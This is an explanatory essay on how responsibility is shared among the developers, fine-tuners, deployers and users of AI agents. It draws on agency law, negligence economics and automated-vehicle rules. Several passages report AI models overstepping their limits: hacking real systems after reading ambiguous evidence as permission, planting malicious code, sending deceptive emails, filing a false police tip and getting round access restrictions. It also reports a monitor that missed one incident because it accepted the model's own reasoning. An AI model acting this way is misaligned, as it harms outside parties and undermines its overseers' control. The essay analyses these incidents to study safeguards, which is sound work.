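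In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which it said had believed they were in a simulation. It revised this view in September after replaying the runs with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead far less often.

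The revision affects how blame is divided. If even a sensible model would have been fooled, most of the fault lies in how the two companies set up the test, but the developer is more responsible if its model disregarded good evidence. Anthropic assessed its own product both times, so the independent investigation it has commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, should carry more weight.

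A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute looks more like the case of the oxygen and the cautery. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model was deliberately run without its safeguards against hacking. There was a reason for each decision, but together they allowed the model to plant malicious code in a real software project and send deceptive emails to real developers, according to Martin. Somebody needed to check whether the two decisions were safe in combination.

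In August, Anthropic asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, state which targets and actions are allowed, and monitor the run as it happens. It also asked them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access. If someone has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, whereas a model that has accepted the false claim may explain away evidence to the contrary. C could likewise write "Do not order more than £500 of stock" instead of "The ordering tool cannot accept more than £500".

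### A tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the October cases, which did not involve hacking exercises. Models submitted forms they should not have, ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

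In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and used its form to report seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions had barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

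Anthropic relied on the model to recognise that a false witness statement is destructive, though it could have set the browser tool to block all submissions or chosen the websites in advance. The police had far less opportunity to prevent the tip, because they had no dealings with Anthropic and a tip line has to accept messages from strangers. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. A company that sends agents to random websites has no right to rely on their spam filters.

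According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

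PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, says Anthropic acknowledges that clearer instructions might have prevented some of these failures. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic also wants other layers of defence. That seems right, because a list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of, and an agent can complete a task in more ways than most authors will anticipate.

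### Logs, limits, directories and agency law

Four proposals would each make it safer to rely on an agent, but they work at different points.

| Proposal | Effect on the syrup order | Effect on the police tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify agents and log their actions | Shows afterwards how 60 bottles became 60 cases | Lets the police see at once that software sent the tip, and whose it was |
| Limit what an agent may do | Stops the order if the limit concerns its price | Stops the tip if the browser blocks submissions |
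| Have directories vet tools | None, since each tool would pass | None, since the browser tool worked properly |
| Treat the agent's acts as its deployer's | C answers for the order, with an exception for obvious mistakes | Anthropic answers for the tip |

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. With an identifier, F's system could recognise C's software and look up whom to contact about a strange order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls for logs that form an auditable chain from the source data to the final effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. In the syrup case, the essential entries would be E's reply, the agent's request to F, and F's confirmation.

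The log should record the agent's actions as well as its stated reasons, because details such as network addresses and form submissions are harder to explain away. Reed and colleagues warn that a model's explanation can be plausible without being true. Anthropic found a related problem when it tested a new monitor on the old transcripts. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

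Somebody also has to read the logs. Anthropic's search for similar incidents eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, under 2%, for Claude to review, which was still too many for any human team to read. C's pharmacy agent would produce far fewer logs, and a daily list of unusual orders might be enough. But if C keeps logs and never looks at them, they will mostly help the opposing side in a lawsuit, because they prove that C could have known about the problem.

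Limits apply before harm occurs. Darapaneni and colleagues place the check at the tool call, when the program passes the model's request to the outside world. This check does not depend on the model's judgement, but someone has to choose the right limit. A maximum quantity of 100 would have let the syrup order through, because the number in the request was only 60, whereas a maximum price of £500 would have stopped it. Limits should therefore apply to the consequences of an action, in money or in people affected, wherever the program can calculate them.

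A listing in a tool directory is limited evidence that a tool can be trusted. The official MCP Registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, checks that publishers control the names they publish under but leaves the scanning of code to others. C can therefore learn who published a tool, but little about whether it works. Even if a directory also examined the code, its approval would cover only one version, as the Postmark case shows, and it couldn't test every combination in which the tool might be used. C should keep the agent on the version it has approved and allow a new one only after another check. If a tool runs on the supplier's own server, C can't control the version, so it needs a promise of advance notice and a way to detect changes.

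The last proposal borrows from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin argue that the law should judge AI by objective standards of behaviour and hold the people and companies that use it responsible. Software is not a legal person, so C's assistant can't be an agent in the strict legal sense, but a court can still attribute its acts to C, as the tribunal in *Moffatt* did with Air Canada's chatbot.

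Reed and colleagues mention a model law for automated contracts from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, which takes roughly this approach. The user of an automated system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. C would normally have to pay for what its agent ordered. But F had C's past orders on file, and this one was twelve times the usual size. C could argue that F ought to have realised that something was wrong. (The model law is a template and binds nobody until a country adopts it.)

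The same body of law has long covered agents who recruit helpers. A human agent may appoint a subagent only with the principal's authority, and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Software can't bear that responsibility, so it has to fall on a company. The requirement for authority transfers easily to software. C should decide whether its agent may use tools outside an approved list, and if C allows this, it should bear the risk towards outsiders.

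According to Reed and colleagues, a principal's responsibility for a human agent or a machine depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions the principal took. This leaves a gap when an agent does something nobody could have foreseen. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger to third parties. It probably isn't adequate for third parties such as the companies whose systems the models broke into, which had no part in the test and no way to judge its safety. If the deployer were liable to them without proof of carelessness, they wouldn't have to find out which of several firms left a connection open. The deployer could then recover a share from its suppliers, using the logs to help work out how much.

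None of this is settled for the 2026 incidents. Anthropic is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to organise repairs, but it does not determine how legal responsibility is shared. Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any of the affected organisations were considering legal action, and none of the four companies answered.

### Asking a person to approve each step

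Many deployers would rather have a person approve every action, and the MCP specification recommends that a human be able to refuse a tool call. Human approval is attractive because C can require it without any agreement with E or F, and can then say that a pharmacist approved every action.

D did consent to the syrup order. The question on the screen was about "60 × children's fever syrup", which matched the 60 bottles D knew the shop was short. More attention would not have helped much, because the question contained the same ambiguity as the order. An approval protects against an error only if the person can see what the agent got wrong.

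People also see a great many permission requests. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93 per cent of them. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But the rarer bad requests are, the more easily people will miss them, as with errors in AI advice.

Approval would be worth more if agents asked fewer and better questions. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic found that confining the same agent to a restricted part of the computer reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in the company's internal use, because the agent could work freely inside the boundary. If D faces 200 requests a day and needs ten seconds to read each one, reading them all takes 33 minutes. A similar reduction would leave 32 requests, and D could give each a full minute in about the same time.

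Automatic checks can handle some of the rest. Anthropic found that the classifiers it uses to block dangerous actions in Claude Code would have stopped two of the three main hacking incidents. A check that misses one in three shouldn't be the only safeguard, but fatigue doesn't affect it, and C could reserve D's attention for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

For those, the screen should show the result of the action in terms D can compare with what D already knows. A line reading "720 bottles, £2,160, usual order 60 bottles" would probably have stopped the order. C chose the agent and designed the screen, so it could have included that line. If C showed only "60" and later blamed D for clicking "yes", it would be relying on D to catch an error that C had hidden.

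## Where reliance on others should end

If A, B, C and D each repeated all the others' tests, the pharmacy assistant would cost far more and might be little safer. Each party needs a way to decide when to check for itself. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic economic test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. A party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm's probability multiplied by its size. In a supply chain, each party should count only the harm that remains after the others have taken their own precautions.

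### What a second check is worth

Suppose a dosing error would cause a loss of £1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, so the expected loss is £10,000. B and C can each run a check that costs £2,000 and cuts that chance by 90 per cent, and the two checks work independently. The table also gives the figures for a loss of £10 million.

| Size of loss | Checks | Cost of checks | Expected loss that remains | Total |
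| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £1 million | None | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| £1 million | One | £2,000 | £1,000 | £3,000 |
| £1 million | Two | £4,000 | £100 | £4,100 |
| £10 million | None | £0 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| £10 million | One | £2,000 | £10,000 | £12,000 |
| £10 million | Two | £4,000 | £1,000 | £5,000 |

At the smaller loss, the second check costs £2,000 and saves £900, so C should rely on B. At the larger loss, it saves £9,000, so both B and C should check. The second check breaks even at a loss of about £2.2 million.

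The cost of a second check matters as much as the size of the loss. Even for a £1 million loss, the check is worth making if it costs less than £900. Comparing a dose with a label takes seconds, which is a good economic reason for the German rule that a doctor must at least glance at what a colleague supplies.

C may also doubt whether B ran its check at all. If the chance that B did is *q*, C's own check is worth its price when

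£9,000 × (1 − 0.9*q*) > £2,000,

which is true if *q* is below about 86 per cent. So at the smaller loss, C needs to be fairly confident in B before it can sensibly skip the check.

Often C can ask B whether it has checked. Suppose the chance that it has, *q*, is 70 per cent, and looking at B's test records costs £100. C's own costs plus the remaining loss come to £3,700 if C does nothing, £2,370 if it always checks, and £1,700 if it asks first and checks only when B has not. Asking works only if B keeps honest records, which is an argument for making B keep them.

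A check further upstream can protect several deployers at once. Suppose three pharmacy chains each face the £1 million risk and each already has one check in place. A further independent check by A costs £2,000 and saves each chain £900, or £2,700 in total, although no single chain would have found a second check worthwhile.

Companies rarely know these probabilities, and any figure for a child's injury is partly arbitrary. A company deciding for itself will also count only the loss it expects to bear. If B expects to pay a tenth of a £10 million loss, a second check that saves £9,000 in total is worth only £900 to B, and B will skip it. Courts therefore have to count the whole loss, including the child's.

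### Two checks with the same blind spot

The second check was worthwhile at £10 million because it caught errors that the first had missed. If C's check misses exactly the same errors as B's, the expected loss after both is still £10,000. The total is £14,000, £2,000 more than with one check.

This could easily happen if B and C both used a public set of dosing questions in which every question named the strength. The assistant would pass both times, and neither company would learn how the assistant responds when a question leaves the strength out.

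At £10 million, the second check is worth £2,000 only if it catches at least a fifth of the errors the first one missed. A crude check that caught half of them would save £5,000. C may therefore gain more from spending an afternoon checking against its own product list than from an expensive repeat of B's tests. An exact repeat would still protect C if B never ran its tests, but asking B for the records is a cheaper safeguard.

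### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Legislators could also require checks, but Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that regulating the firm that adapts a model to a particular use can make the product less safe. In their economic model, a base developer brings a product to some level of safety, and a fine-tuner can then raise it further. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two companies share. Each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes.

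With the simplest numbers and an equal split of the revenue, the profits are

developer: ½*s*₁ − *s*₀²

fine-tuner: ½*s*₁ − (*s*₁ − *s*₀)²,

where *s*₀ is the level of safety after the developer's work and *s*₁ the final level. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, the point at which a little more safety would cost as much as it earned. The final level is 0.50, and each company's profit is 0.1875.

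Suppose the law requires the fine-tuner, but not the developer, to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer knows that the fine-tuner must reach 0.49, so it invests nothing and its profit rises to 0.245. The fine-tuner makes the whole investment and barely breaks even. Safety ends up at 0.49, slightly lower than with no rule. By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would bring safety down to 0.38. In the paper's worked example, where the companies renegotiate their shares, safety also falls to 0.49.

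Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, some weak minimum will backfire in this way, but a minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot. Rules for both companies can do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the fine-tuner 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. A promise alone would not achieve this, because once the developer had invested, the fine-tuner would earn more by adding only 0.25, which the rule forbids.

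The model is theoretical and isn't backed by data. It treats safety as a single number that both companies can see and a regulator can enforce, and it leaves out accidents and lawsuits. A developer that might have to compensate the child would have less reason to stop investing. The model also assumes that a fine-tuner can only add safety, but real fine-tuning often removes some. Nobody knows whether any actual law corresponds to a weak minimum or a strong one.

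Sharing the work is also better in the model, whereas in the example of the £2,000 checks, a single check was better at the smaller loss. The results differ because a check has a fixed price, so running it twice may be wasteful. In the model, each further improvement costs more than the last, so reaching 0.50 costs 0.25 if one company does it alone and 0.125 in total if two share it. Comparing the assistant with a product list is like the single check, and one company can do it. Making an AI model guess less often is more like the gradual improvement, and both A and B can contribute.

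The result points to a risk in one part of *Webb*, the Californian asbestos case. The court counted the buyer's own legal duty in the supplier's favour, which might lead a supplier to do less. The requirement that a supplier first do its own part limits this risk, and a court should apply it strictly to A.

### What should end reliance

Notice of a failure is the best-established reason to stop relying on someone, and courts in several countries recognise it. They say less about how much notice is enough, but the 86 per cent threshold is a rough guide.

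Say C is 95 per cent confident that B tested every strength. In any month, C has a 2 per cent chance of receiving a complaint about a doubled dose if B did the tests and a 20 per cent chance if it did not. After one such complaint, C's confidence should fall to

(0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.20) ≈ 66 per cent,

so C should check for itself. A vague complaint that the assistant "gets things wrong" is weaker evidence. If its chances are 10 and 20 per cent, one complaint leaves C's confidence at about 90 per cent, and a second from an independent source lowers it to about 83.

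One complaint that includes the question and the wrong answer should therefore be enough to end C's reliance on B, as should a failed test that C can repeat. An incident report from another company counts if it concerns the same model and a similar task. A news story about chatbots making mistakes does not, because C learns nothing new about B from it. C can start relying on B again once B has corrected the fault and C has retried the question that failed, but B's assurance alone should not be enough.

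The main objection, which Ramakrishnan raises about liability in general, is that it rewards companies for not looking for faults. Courts can reduce the problem by treating a company as knowing whatever it would have learned from a reasonable complaints system. They could also count a prompt investigation in the company's favour, though companies would still fear creating evidence.

Very severe harm is a reason for a second check even when nobody has noticed an error, as the figures for the £10 million loss show. But almost any general-purpose model could contribute to some disaster, so a rule based on severity alone would require everyone to check for everything. Whether a party must check should also depend on how likely the harm is and whether that party's check could find the danger.

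Adding a second checker can also make both checkers less careful. If each catches only 68 per cent of errors because each counts on the other, together they miss about 10 per cent (0.32 × 0.32), the same as one careful person who catches 90 per cent. Where a second check is necessary, each party should have its own named task and record its result before seeing the other's.

A partner may also be willing to check but unable to. A knows that B cannot inspect the parameters of a model that stays on A's servers, and C knows that most parents cannot judge whether a dose is right for their child's weight. It makes little sense to assume that people will do what they cannot do. Swiss traffic law reflects this by requiring extra care around children.

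Requiring A to test for every customer that cannot do its own testing could reward incompetence. A might refuse to supply small firms, and other firms might avoid learning how to test. A's duty to test should therefore depend on what A actually knows about B's abilities. B should remain liable for taking on work it could not do properly, as the Nuremberg court said of junior doctors. A could often solve the problem by giving B a test that B can run.

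Shared blind spots call for a different kind of check, because repeating the same one would not help. But most language models learn from similar data, so someone can always suggest that two of them share an unknown weakness. If that possibility alone were enough to require a different check, nobody could rely on anyone. It is more reasonable to require one only when a party knows about, or could easily discover, a common source of blind spots, such as the same test questions, the same outside tester, or B's use of A's model to grade the answers of an assistant built on that model.

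Sometimes only one party can remove a danger. If A hosts the model, only A can retrain it, while only C can take the assistant off its counters. A party in that position cannot reasonably wait for others to act. But it may not know about the danger, and a cloud company should not have to inspect every product it could switch off. Sole control should therefore create a duty to act on known dangers, but not a general duty to search for them. A company might try to escape this duty by giving up control, for example by publishing a model's parameters. A court could then ask whether the company was careful in deciding to do so.

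### Duties that stay with their holder

The holder of a non-delegable duty can give the task to someone else but remains answerable for it. The holder cannot use the defence that it chose a competent contractor and had no reason for doubt.

In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council's duty to her was non-delegable, so the council would be liable if the people running the lesson had been careless. Lord Sumption limited such duties mainly to claimants who are vulnerable or dependent, are in the defendant's care, and have no control over how the defendant performs its task. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to the owner of a dental practice whose self-employed dentists had treated a patient.

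C's pharmacy resembles the dental practice in some ways. But in *Farraj v King's Healthcare* (2009), the Court of Appeal did not hold a hospital liable for an independent laboratory's mistake with a tissue sample. If a pharmacist uses B's assistant as a source of information, B is more like the laboratory. If the app advises a parent directly, the assistant does much of the pharmacist's job, and the comparison with the dentists is stronger. No English court has decided the point. Even if C's duty were non-delegable, the family would still have to show that someone had been careless.

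Making C pay for B's carelessness may be preferable to making C repeat all of B's tests. C would have a reason to choose B well, ask for records and make sure that B was insured. If C did have to pay, it could then recover its loss from B. However, a small pharmacy might have to pay for a mistake it had no means of finding.

Some dangers appear only after a product is in use, so German courts also require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, by collecting complaints and following new research, and to warn users or take other steps if a danger emerges. In a 1986 case, a rider had died on a Honda motorcycle fitted with another company's handlebar fairing. The Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer's duty to monitor can extend to dangers that arise when its product is used with other companies' accessories. This duty fits such combined risks best, since nobody may be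 able to see them before the sale.

American law is more cautious about requiring warnings after sale. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* would require one if the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify users who are probably unaware of it, and can reach them effectively, and if the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. A developer that hosts its model can easily identify and reach its business customers, but one that published the model's parameters may only be able to post a notice on the download page.

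The EU's new Product Liability Directive also gives software makers a reason to keep monitoring their products after sale. A manufacturer cannot escape liability on the ground that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was a missing safety update within its control. B therefore cannot rely on a successful launch indefinitely. If C adds new medicines or A changes the hosted model, B has to check whether its earlier results still hold.

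### When a driver may look away

Legislators have already dealt in detail with one kind of reliance on a machine. *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), from the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, creates the role of the "user-in-charge", a person who sits in an authorised vehicle and could take control but is letting an authorised feature drive. If the car then speeds or runs a red light, the user-in-charge is not guilty of an offence for how it was driven.

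The authorisation for a self-driving feature has to define what the user may rely on. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, it must state how to switch the feature on and off, and the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle is safe enough to drive itself.

The protection normally ends after a "transition demand", which PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) explains as a demand from the vehicle that the user take control within a set period. The protection also fails if the user tampered with the equipment to make the feature work outside its authorised conditions, and it never covers the user's own fitness to drive. A user commits an offence by switching the feature on when it would be obvious to a competent and careful user that the vehicle's state made this dangerous.

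Under one provision, a user remains protected after the authorities withdraw an authorisation if the user could not reasonably be expected to know of the withdrawal. A similar rule for AI would let C rely on B's certificate until C learned, or should have learned, that it had been withdrawn. It would also give whoever withdrew the certificate a reason to tell C directly.

These British rules have hardly been tested yet. The user-in-charge provision was not in force when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) became law. Under the Act, the safety principles that will guide authorisation need the approval of both Houses, and they were still a draft in September 2026, when ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) appeared.

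Germany acted earlier. Since 2017, section 1b of the Road Traffic Act, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), has let drivers turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls while an automated system drives. They must stay alert enough to take over, and must do so without delay in two situations:

- The system asks them to.
- They recognise, or obvious circumstances should make them recognise, that the conditions for using the system properly no longer exist.

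The Deutscher Bundestag's January 2026 bill, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, renames the technology in this section but does not change the driver's duties.

The two countries differ most in the second situation, where the system fails to notice that it has left the conditions for which it was designed. A German driver must still react to obvious signs, while a British user generally keeps the protection until the car has demanded that they take over and the time to respond has run out. The German rule is closer to the reliance principle, which ends at a concrete sign of error. But it requires people to notice trouble while allowing them to look elsewhere, and the experiments on doctors and radiologists give reason to doubt how well they will do this. The British rule gives the user a clearer signal and leaves more responsibility with the manufacturer.

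Both schemes depend on records. In Britain, the accused user has to prove that the feature was driving and that the time to take over had not run out. German law requires the car to record when the system was in use and when it asked the driver to take over, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The same report explains that the vehicle's keeper is liable without fault and that victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, so they can still be compensated when the driver was allowed to look away. Insurers then often struggle to recover the money from manufacturers, because a software fault is hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data.

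For fully driverless vehicles, the Bundesministerium der Justiz text also sets duties that continue after approval, so neither the keeper nor the manufacturer can rely on the original approval alone. The keeper must have the systems maintained regularly and ensure that the person supervising the vehicle from outside carries out their duties. The manufacturer must show throughout the vehicle's working life that its electronics are secure against attack. If it discovers tampering, it must tell the authorities and act.

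German drivers have had little chance to use section 1b. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering the systems it covers. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste attribute these decisions to high costs and weak demand.

C's assistant lacks almost all the safeguards that make it acceptable for a driver to look away in an automated car. No authority has approved it for a defined set of questions, and it gives no warning when it reaches the limit of what it can answer safely. If it instead asked for the strength, or passed the question to a pharmacist and waited, that would serve the same purpose as a transition demand. C could then reasonably let staff pay less attention to the other answers, provided it had tested whether the assistant reliably stopped when it should.

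### What each party may assume

The table applies these rules to the pharmacy example. "Law" marks a rule that a statute or court has established in at least one of the legal systems discussed, though courts have not yet applied most of these rules to an AI supply chain. "Proposal" marks a rule that the arguments support but no legislature or leading court has settled.

| Party | May assume | Must check | What ends the assumption |
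| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, base developer | B will pass on A's warnings, if A gave them and has good reason to trust B (law) | The model's general faults, and whether B knows of them (law). How typical fine-tuning changes the model (proposal) | Signs that B ignores warnings (law). A known fault that only A can fix (proposal) |
| B, fine-tuner | A has disclosed the serious general faults it knows about (proposal) | The altered model, for the uses B sells it for, and whether its data fit C's plans (law) | A fault that appears in A's documents or B's own tests (law). Tests that share A's known blind spots (proposal) |
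| C, deployer | B has tested the assistant for the uses in its instructions (law) | Its own product list, and whether answers look plausible (law). How many errors its pharmacists miss (proposal) | A specific complaint, or an unusual use that C itself has planned (law). Very severe harm that a different check could prevent (proposal) |
| D as pharmacist | C has told staff about the limits it knows of (proposal) | Each dose against the label (law) | A doubtful dose, or one that comes without a strength (law) |
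| D as parent | The pharmacy stands behind the answers in its app (proposal, with some support from *Moffatt*) | The strength on the bottle, when the app asks for it (proposal) | An answer that plainly contradicts the label (proposal) |
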